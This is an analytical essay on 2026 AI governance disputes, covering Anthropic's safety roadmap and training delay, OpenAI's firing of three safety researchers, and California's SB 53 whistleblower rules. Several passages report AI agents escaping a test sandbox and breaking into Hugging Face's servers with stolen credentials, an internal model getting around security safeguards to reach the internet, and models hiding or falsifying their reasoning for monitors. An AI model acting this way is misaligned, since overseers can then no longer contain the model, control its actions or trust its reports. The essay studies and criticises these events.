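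The Roadmap has also produced some results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. This fits Karnofsky's theory that setting achievable goals helps get work done. But Anthropic chose the goal, thought from the start that it would probably succeed, and judged its own success.

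Under the old policy, a researcher who wanted a pause could point to a test result and say that Anthropic had already promised to stop. Without a general rule, they now have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that stopping is wise. That depends on what rivals are doing, how governments would react and how convincing the evidence looks to outsiders, and a safety researcher may know little about any of these. Staff can still report breaches of the policy anonymously, but leaders who follow the new procedures and decide to accept a serious risk may not have breached it.

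As a result, leaders' own beliefs matter more. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not say what evidence would convince him. Karnofsky also thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document. Outsiders can't hold him to what it says, though colleagues who have read it may be able to.

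Karnofsky accepts that such policies depend mostly on people inside who take them seriously. An adviser like him, trusted by the officer and the chief executive, could now do more to bring about a pause than the text of the policy. But if people with his access leave, or come to care more about keeping up with rivals, the company could publish every required report and still go ahead with a model the old policy would have stopped.

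## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. In October it fired Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two researchers who had helped investigate the break-in, and Jasmine Wang, a colleague on its safety staff. The company accused all three of mishandling sensitive information. They replied that they had been doing their jobs, which for Korbak and Balesni meant talking to people outside OpenAI.

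### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face and obtain information they needed for a task. AI executives publicly demanded more details. OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee and followed by a technical report, but Fortune (2026) noted on July 24 that the company had given no timeline.

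A coalition of AI policy, safety and research leaders asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation, supported by outside auditors. OpenAI itself commissioned an investigation, bringing in METR and letting researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about the hack. METR published a detailed report in late August. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the report helped show the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, though it described the investigation as "brief".

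The investigators did not work for OpenAI, but they could read only the records OpenAI let them see. They probably also needed someone inside the company to explain those records and suggest others to request. An outside investigation like this can therefore depend heavily on how freely its inside contact talks.

### The three researchers' jobs

Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. He had joined OpenAI to work on monitorability, helped write the company's safety strategy, and studied why Astra was less monitorable.

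Balesni helped found Apollo Research in 2023. At OpenAI he tested models for misaligned behaviour and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He was also trying to get rival companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which continued the work of a joint paper he and Korbak had led. Nobody at OpenAI could order Anthropic or Google DeepMind to agree, so he had to rely on persuasion.

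*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a programme manager on the safety team. She interned at OpenAI in 2019, later led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025, where she co-led its work on safety cases. She also coined "pacing", the term staff at several AI companies adopted in July when they called for slower development.

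As far as anyone has reported, none of the three researchers could approve or block a launch. Their influence came from their expertise and the people they could talk to inside and outside the company.

### The firings and the replies

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal was the first to report, on October 1, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said at the time that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

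The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on Thursday, October 8. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve the monitorability of its models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with such groups.

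OpenAI wrote on X the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. The company called the violations a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo, which it said an unnamed research leader had shared with staff on Wednesday, the day before the letter became public. The leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, so management had evidently seen them before the public did. One recommendation was stricter than OpenAI's policy. The researchers wanted companies to avoid any development that further reduced monitorability while they relied on it for safety, whereas OpenAI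 had promised only to stay within a limit it had not defined. Neither the memo nor the public statement is known to have changed that limit.

### Where the accounts conflict

Each of the three reported a reason that OpenAI had given for the dismissal, and Wang's had nothing to do with outside evaluators.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | Records that could help settle it |
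|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | His messages to METR, and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He shared no intellectual property, removed sensitive details and consulted his managers | The documents he shared, and accounts from the managers and directors he consulted |
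| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened a sensitive email by accident | Her requests to IT, the access logs, and her report to the executive |

Korbak said he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said nobody told him which messages were the problem or put anything in writing. Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns.

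OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The word "beyond" suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint, which is close to what Korbak says he heard. Both accounts of his dismissal could be accurate if the managers who fired him mentioned only one of several reasons.

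Wang opened the wrong email, which doesn't fit the theory that OpenAI was punishing contact with outside safety groups, unless the email was an excuse. But if she told the executive within minutes, as she says, dismissing her immediately for that alone looks severe. OpenAI may have found other violations, but it has not described any.

The three also denied rumours that they had leaked the information behind The Information's September report on Astra's design, and said the article had harmed their own effort to agree limits across companies. They said OpenAI had never raised with them a further allegation about a shared board-level memo. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of either.

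OpenAI has not published the policies it says the researchers broke, the findings of its investigation or an example of a violation. The researchers have not published their messages, Wang's requests to IT or any written approval for what they shared. Each side may have legal reasons for withholding this material, since employers usually keep personnel files private and former staff may still be bound by confidentiality. METR should have its own copies of Korbak's messages, but it declined to comment on the firings. It depends on AI companies for access to their models and records, so it had reason to stay out of the dispute.

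On October 23, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the same two positions. No lawsuit, official finding or new document appears to have come out in November or early December.

Proof that the three had broken a rule would not by itself show why OpenAI fired them. Suppose three quarters of the employees who regularly talk to outside researchers have ever broken a strict reading of the confidentiality policy. If OpenAI investigated three of these employees chosen at random, it would find violations by all three about 42% of the time (0.75³). OpenAI could therefore be right that the three researchers broke the policy even if they are right about why it fired them. The best evidence on motive would be how OpenAI treated other employees who had done the same things.

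### Why unwritten permission is hard to defend

The researchers wrote that OpenAI's internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. The company said its policies were clear. It may well have had clear general rules on confidential information but had not settled how they applied to outsiders it had invited to read confidential records.

Staff usually fill such a gap by asking a manager, getting an informal yes and going ahead. Balesni says he discussed the cross-company work with directors and top executives and understood that senior people supported it, which was enough for him to proceed. But an investigator who reads his messages months later may find the document he sent and no record of the conversation in which someone approved it. An executive may also remember the conversation differently, or may have approved the aim without thinking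 about the details.

Someone with formal authority, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, can defend a decision by pointing to a written policy. Korbak could point to his role as METR's contact, but that role did not settle what he could tell METR or how bluntly. The most useful information an insider can give is often something the evaluator wouldn't have known to ask for, and a company can easily call it sensitive.

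The employer also controls most of the evidence. OpenAI wrote the policies, ran the investigation and kept the records. After a guard took his badge, Korbak presumably could no longer search his old messages for proof that someone had approved them.

OpenAI had legitimate reasons to restrict what staff shared. Records of a hack can reveal unfixed security weaknesses and information about the victim. Details of a model's design are valuable to competitors, and Balesni's work brought him into contact with them. A company can't let every employee decide alone what is safe to disclose, and even a well-meaning researcher can cause harm by sharing something. These are strong arguments for rules, but they don't show that the three researchers broke them.

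The written rules that the researchers requested would protect staff better, but rules can be too strict. If a lawyer had to approve every message, the contact person would only pass on official answers, which an evaluator could get without a contact. A written mandate listing what the contact may share freely and what needs approval might work better. It would give the contact a little formal authority, much as ethics staff at other companies got their voluntary reviews made compulsory while they still had leaders' support.

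OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity, and that the company admonished him for sharing it with the board after a major security incident. *OpenAI #8*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, stressed that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, though OpenAI had not disputed it in more than a week. In both 2024 and 2026, OpenAI cited confidentiality when it dismissed safety staff, and a memo to or from the board came up in the dispute. Two episodes are too few to show a pattern, particularly since companies also fire people for leaks that have nothing to do with safety.

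### Evidence of a chilling effect

The three researchers' most serious claim was that talk about the firings had made their colleagues still at OpenAI afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Wang wrote that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people avoid things they are allowed to do because they fear punishment.

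The researchers probably still had friends at OpenAI who told them about the mood there. But they were parties to the dispute, and they had left only about a week earlier. No current employee appears to have confirmed the claim under their own name, but this is weak evidence against it because a frightened employee would be unlikely to speak publicly. The research leader wrote in the memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." This suggests that management thought staff needed reassurance, although the press coverage alone could have prompted the statement.

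Similar complaints go back to at least 2024. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. If he was right, OpenAI had already become less open before Korbak and Balesni joined. The letter's description of a long tradition of openness may therefore be too generous, and the firings may have reinforced an existing fear.

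The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. The company went ahead with its pilot of embedded assessors in November, so it did not abandon outside evaluation altogether. But employees could become more careful about what they tell assessors even if the assessors' formal access stayed the same, and outsiders would notice only if the assessors complained. OpenAI could test for this by comparing how often staff contacted outside researchers, how many joint papers they started, and how many concerns they reported internally before and after October. It has published none of these figures. AIWI's planned staff survey may show whether OpenAI employees are more reluctant to speak than those at other companies, but without earlier answers for comparison, it could not show that the firings were the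 cause.

Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, because METR published a report on the Hugging Face breach and California requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state. But METR saw the records because OpenAI let it, and reports to the state do not automatically become public. Employees therefore remain an important source of information, so it is important to know when the law protects them.

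### What California's SB 53 protects

The whistleblower sections of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on January 1, 2026. They forbid frontier developers from punishing employees for certain disclosures, or from using a policy or contract to prevent those disclosures. The protection depends on who the employee is, what they disclose and who receives it.

The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include injuries or deaths caused by loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Korbak and Balesni would probably be covered because they investigated the breach. Wang probably would be too, depending on what her work on safety cases involved. A product engineer who came across the same evidence might not be covered.

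The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's own transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It must also arise in particular ways, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The Hugging Face breach did not cause harm on that scale, but the law doesn't require employees to wait for a catastrophe. Evidence that the same weakness could lead to a far worse attack might count, but routine technical notes would not.

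The employee must also report to one of the recipients the law lists: the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

| What a covered employee discloses | Recipient | Would SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a catastrophic danger | Attorney General | Yes |
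| Evidence of a catastrophic danger | The employee's manager | Yes |
| Evidence of a catastrophic danger | METR | No, because METR is not on the list |
| Evidence of a catastrophic danger | A journalist, or the public on X | No, for the same reason |
| Technical details that show no such danger | METR | No, because of both the content and the recipient |

SB 53 would therefore not protect an employee who shared material with an outside evaluator, even if the material revealed a serious danger and the company had hired the evaluator to look for it. Korbak could argue that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to METR, but that argument would rest on his job and his employer's permission rather than on whistleblower protection. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of workers who report illegal conduct, but it too is written for reports to government bodies and people inside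 the company.

SB 53 could still help a dismissed researcher indirectly. If an employee warned a manager about a catastrophic danger and was later fired over messages to METR, they could sue over the earlier warning. They would have to show that the warning was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The company would then have to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. A lawsuit could also force the company to hand over the records missing from the public dispute.

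None of the three has publicly identified such a warning. Balesni's talks with directors and executives about monitorability come closest, but discussing a possible agreement between companies is probably not the same as reporting a specific danger. Korbak, Wang and Balesni also wrote that they had worked within OpenAI's norms, which concerns what the company allowed rather than what the law protects.

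SB 53 provides only some of the reporting channels that the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter requested. Employees can report concerns to regulators, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process and share the reports with their directors every quarter. But the law does not create the independent expert body that the signatories wanted. Legislators could provide this channel by adding approved evaluators to the list of those who may receive reports, with limits on what they may do with trade secrets. Until then, employees who work with METR need their employer's permission and would be safer having it in writing.

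## The 2026 staff statement on pacing and Anthropic's training delay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement about slowing AI development. In the following months, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that reached more than 100 million people, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI told reporters that they feared their employers' newest models. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the July statement himself and had other reasons to act, so employees may not have caused the delay, even though the order of events suggests they did.

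### What the July statement asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked only that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as companies automate AI research. It argued that once AI systems did much of this research, models' abilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society might then need more time. It also argued that no company or country would want to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow everyone down together.

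The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown or ask their employers to do anything, so a company could have agreed with the whole statement and carried on at full speed. Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes another signatory, Dean Ball, as saying that most signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one.

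Many of the people whom staff would normally petition signed the statement themselves. They included Meta AI's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI. Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann also signed. Amodei, as chief executive, and Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer, could delay a training run themselves. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company and cited its own research on AI systems that help build their successors.

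Critics responded within days. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed their complaints, which included naivety about China and an attempt to write rules that would suit the big companies. Some also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The signatories had an answer, since a company that stopped alone would probably lose its place to a rival. But competition doesn't explain why they didn't ask their employers for even a small step. Such a request would probably have lost them some of their most senior signatures, much as the 2025 paper on readable reasoning might have lost some of its authors if it had made firmer demands.

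### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining rather than safety, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 with a series of posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also done research, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

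One of them was Evan Hubinger, an alignment scientist, who called Coxon "correct" and added, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he urged the colleagues who stayed to change the company. Here, unusually, a colleague who was staying backed the criticism under his own name within a day or so. Hubinger took a risk, though perhaps a small one, since Anthropic's own leaders often describe such dangers.

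Politicians reacted more widely than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that Democrats led the calls for new rules and some Republicans joined them, including Senator Ted Cruz and two members of the House. Cruz said he was working on a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on such legislation "for quite a while", so Coxon drew attention to that bill but did not prompt it.

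Coxon and Leike both accused their employers of putting competition or products ahead of safety, but the public was much readier to listen in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and the midterm elections were eight weeks away. Coxon's resignation would probably have had a much smaller audience in a quieter month.

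Other insiders had also sounded alarmed earlier that month. Days before Coxon's posts, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had said that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Hours before the posts, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to a CNN report relayed in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Any claim that Coxon changed executives' minds has to account for these earlier statements.

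### Amodei's September essay

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He took the phrase in his title from the July statement, which he linked to. The wording had originated with Jasmine Wang, who held a less senior position, at OpenAI.

Amodei said two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He did not cite pressure from his staff as a reason.

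His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the measures that would slow development depended on other companies and governments.

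Rival executives endorsed the essay the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei published, Altman agreed about ninety minutes later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed in the evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the whole thing was an attempt to capture regulators or an "election-season psyop".

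*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) correctly places this consensus after Coxon's resignation, but that order does not establish cause. Amodei's essay was about 3,800 words long and included a commitment to let outsiders into the company. He probably began it before September 8, though Coxon may have hurried its publication or sharpened its tone. Dated drafts would show how much of it existed before then.

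### Disputes inside the companies

By October, reporters were describing something like a revolt by researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) argued that top researchers had gained leverage because so few people can do their work, and companies had offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers. The Financial Times also reported rifts at OpenAI and Anthropic.

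Curi's best examples concern politics rather than training. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. OpenAI said its policy positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company. This source had no reason to flatter the researchers, so the remark is some evidence that they had influence. But other sources told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash, and Brockman would have had reason to reconsider the donation a month before an election anyway.

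On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to keep future models in-house or stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and employees feared that leaders would choose profit over safety.

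Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but few compared with the companies' workforces, since Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. People who fear a model are also more likely to talk to a reporter about it than people who don't. The report is good evidence that the argument was happening and that some employees wanted much more than the July signatories had requested, but it can't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

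*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an Axios report from the same week that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should give up their free will to AI. If the report was right, staff pressure at Anthropic also came from people who saw less reason to slow down.

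The company's relations with outside safety researchers had also worsened. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones, known as recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke to the crowd. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

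### What Anthropic did

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay that proposed principles for federal legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken on its own. These steps apply to different models and have different purposes, but some early coverage described several of them as a single delay.

| Step | What it covers | Size or length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment |
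| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic's misuse filters improve | The filters were not good enough for more capable models |
| Limited internal use | One frontier model | Temporary | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Staff transfers | Technical staff in reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference | More than 100 people | More work on safety and security |
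| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training | To stop a new model from immediately improving the next |
| Embedded evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Ongoing | To let outsiders check safety practices |

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted that the training delay did not affect the models customers could already use. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the delay had helped Anthropic move people to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues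 in its internal systems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious.

The release pause and the limit on internal use had more specific causes. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had found its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm, were below the standard that more capable models needed. Somebody at Anthropic must have tested the classifiers and reported the result, so the pause probably resulted partly from safety staff's ordinary work. The employees who spoke to Axios mainly feared that people could not control the models even if nobody misused them. The pause did not address that fear, though the limit on internal use came closer to doing so.

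Bringing in the evaluators was the step Amodei had promised in September. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that under his plan they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. In autumn 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

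Interviews like these could let researchers who have lost an internal argument raise their concerns with an evaluator whom the company has invited to ask questions. The dismissals at OpenAI show why the company would need to say clearly what staff may tell the evaluator. The evaluators have no reported power to stop a training run, so they too would have to persuade Anthropic's leaders or rely on publicity.

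### How much the steps slow Anthropic

Six weeks is a small part of the time it takes to develop a frontier model, but Amodei called it "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. By those figures, if a Chinese company kept working at full speed, six weeks would use up about 12% to 23% of Anthropic's lead over it. As announced, the delay applied to pretraining, so it did not by itself stop Anthropic from improving models it had already pretrained.

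Critics focused on the 14-day wait. Amodei thought the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen it. Anthropic's own wait, adopted as an experiment, was less than a quarter of the lower figure. Amodei argued that even a short wait would stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

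In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated how much delay this might achieve. He assumed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, and that Anthropic would make no progress during each wait. The six 14-day waits would then add 84 days. He compared Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop.

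Häggström's figure is an upper limit for his six generations, because the company continues its research with the previous model during the wait. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one, the company loses only *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days of work at the new speed during a wait of *w* days. The table uses invented values of *r*.

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
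|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

If each new model doubled the speed of research, six waits of 14 days would delay Anthropic by 42 days in total. The wait causes the longest delay when a new model is a very large improvement, which is also when people most need time to study it. That makes it a sensible way to limit speed, but 14 days is a weak limit. Even in the last row, each generation would delay Anthropic by less than two weeks.

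Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly to Amodei's hope of starting a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices and competitors feel they have to match them. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate", so he thinks getting rivals to match it would not be enough. He also argues that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying at the front.

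The staff transfers are harder to assess. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees, 100 people would be 2% of them, but the transfers came from the much smaller teams that make models more capable. Leike lost his argument at OpenAI because he could not get resources moved from other projects, whereas Anthropic's leaders did move some. The delay also shows that Anthropic will put off a training run even without the general pause commitment it dropped in February, but not that it would accept a pause as long as the old policy might have required.

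### OpenAI's steps in the same months

OpenAI had started earlier in some respects, slowing Astra and pausing some reinforcement learning in August. On September 9, the day after Coxon's posts, it said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. By mid-September it had committed to embedded evaluators, and it began its pilot in November. It delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic's delay followed no such incident, if Amodei's account is right.

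InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) gives the dates of OpenAI's further steps in late November. On November 18 OpenAI published a framework for managing safety throughout a frontier model's life. Four days later Pachocki proposed that the industry measure AI capability by perplexity, a statistic that shows how well a model predicts text. A common measure would be useful for any limit on progress, because companies would otherwise argue about whether a model had crossed it. Hours after Amodei's essay on November 30, Altman and Brockman published their own, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

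Much of the online reaction that InfoQ collected was hostile to both companies. One commenter accused them of using public fear to win government protection from Google, Chinese companies and developers of open models. That theory fits the proposals for legislation better than it fits the delay, which gave competitors time to catch up.

Because OpenAI and Anthropic acted within weeks of each other, the cause was probably something that affected both. That counts against explanations specific to Anthropic, such as Coxon's departure or the stock listing. It doesn't rule out staff pressure, since employees of both companies had signed the July statement and spoken to Axios.

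### Whether staff caused the delay

The July statement is not evidence that employees changed their leaders' minds. Amodei and Kaplan both signed it, so they already believed the industry might need to slow down, and none of the signatories had asked Anthropic to do anything.

The statement may still have made the delay easier. Many employees of AI companies own shares and could lose money if their company falls behind, so an executive who delays a model has to consider how they will react. After July, Amodei knew that many employees at Anthropic and its competitors were worried about the pace of progress. Schulman gave a similar reason for signing, saying that the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

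In September, the only commitment Amodei made for Anthropic alone concerned evaluators, and he left slowing development to agreements with others. By late November, Anthropic had delayed a training run without any such agreement. Several developments in between could help explain the change: METR completed its findings, voters went to the polls, Anthropic listed its shares, and its staff kept arguing.

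The Axios report can't have caused the delay, because when it appeared on November 24 it already included a comment from an Anthropic spokesperson that mentioned delays to pretraining. But the arguments it described may have been going on for months, and Anthropic's leaders would not have needed the report to learn of their employees' fears.

The reasons Amodei gave in September are plausible in themselves. A later finding by METR, which had no stake in Anthropic's success, supported his claim about the speed of progress. Safety researchers also contributed to his other reason. When he described the Hugging Face breach, he cited METR's investigation, for which Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact. An OpenAI employee therefore helped outsiders produce evidence that the head of a rival company used to argue for slowing down. Looking only for resignations and petitions could easily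 miss this kind of influence, which works through evidence rather than protest.

Amodei has also described how employees can influence companies without asking for anything. In his second essay he wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that wants scarce researchers has to take account of their views on safety even when none of them threatens to leave. Coxon's resignation, and the colleagues who agreed with him, would have been an obvious warning. Mowshowitz objects that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

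Politics is at least as good an explanation. Amodei openly connected Anthropic's steps with legislation, presenting them as a demonstration of its belief in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. A company that has already slowed down is more persuasive when it asks for a law that would slow its competitors. Johnson noted that the essay came less than a month after a midterm election in which many voters had turned against AI, and that the Democrats, who had won the House, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an October Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI disaster and wanted to shape the rules that would follow.

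The stock listing, which raised $81 billion on November 19, could have encouraged or discouraged a delay. New shareholders usually want a company to release products sooner, but Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so a visible delay also supported the image it had presented to them. Its shares had fallen below their offer price the week before the essay, and they rose 15.9% on the day it appeared. The rise suggests that investors did not punish the company for the delay, though other news may have moved the price. It can't explain the decision, which Anthropic had already made.

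Anthropic's leaders have also delayed a model without any known pressure from staff. In an interview published by CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, Amodei said the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. That delay was longer than the one in 2026, though Anthropic was then a small private company with no product on the market.

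Internal records could separate these explanations, because each predicts something different about who proposed the delay and when.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
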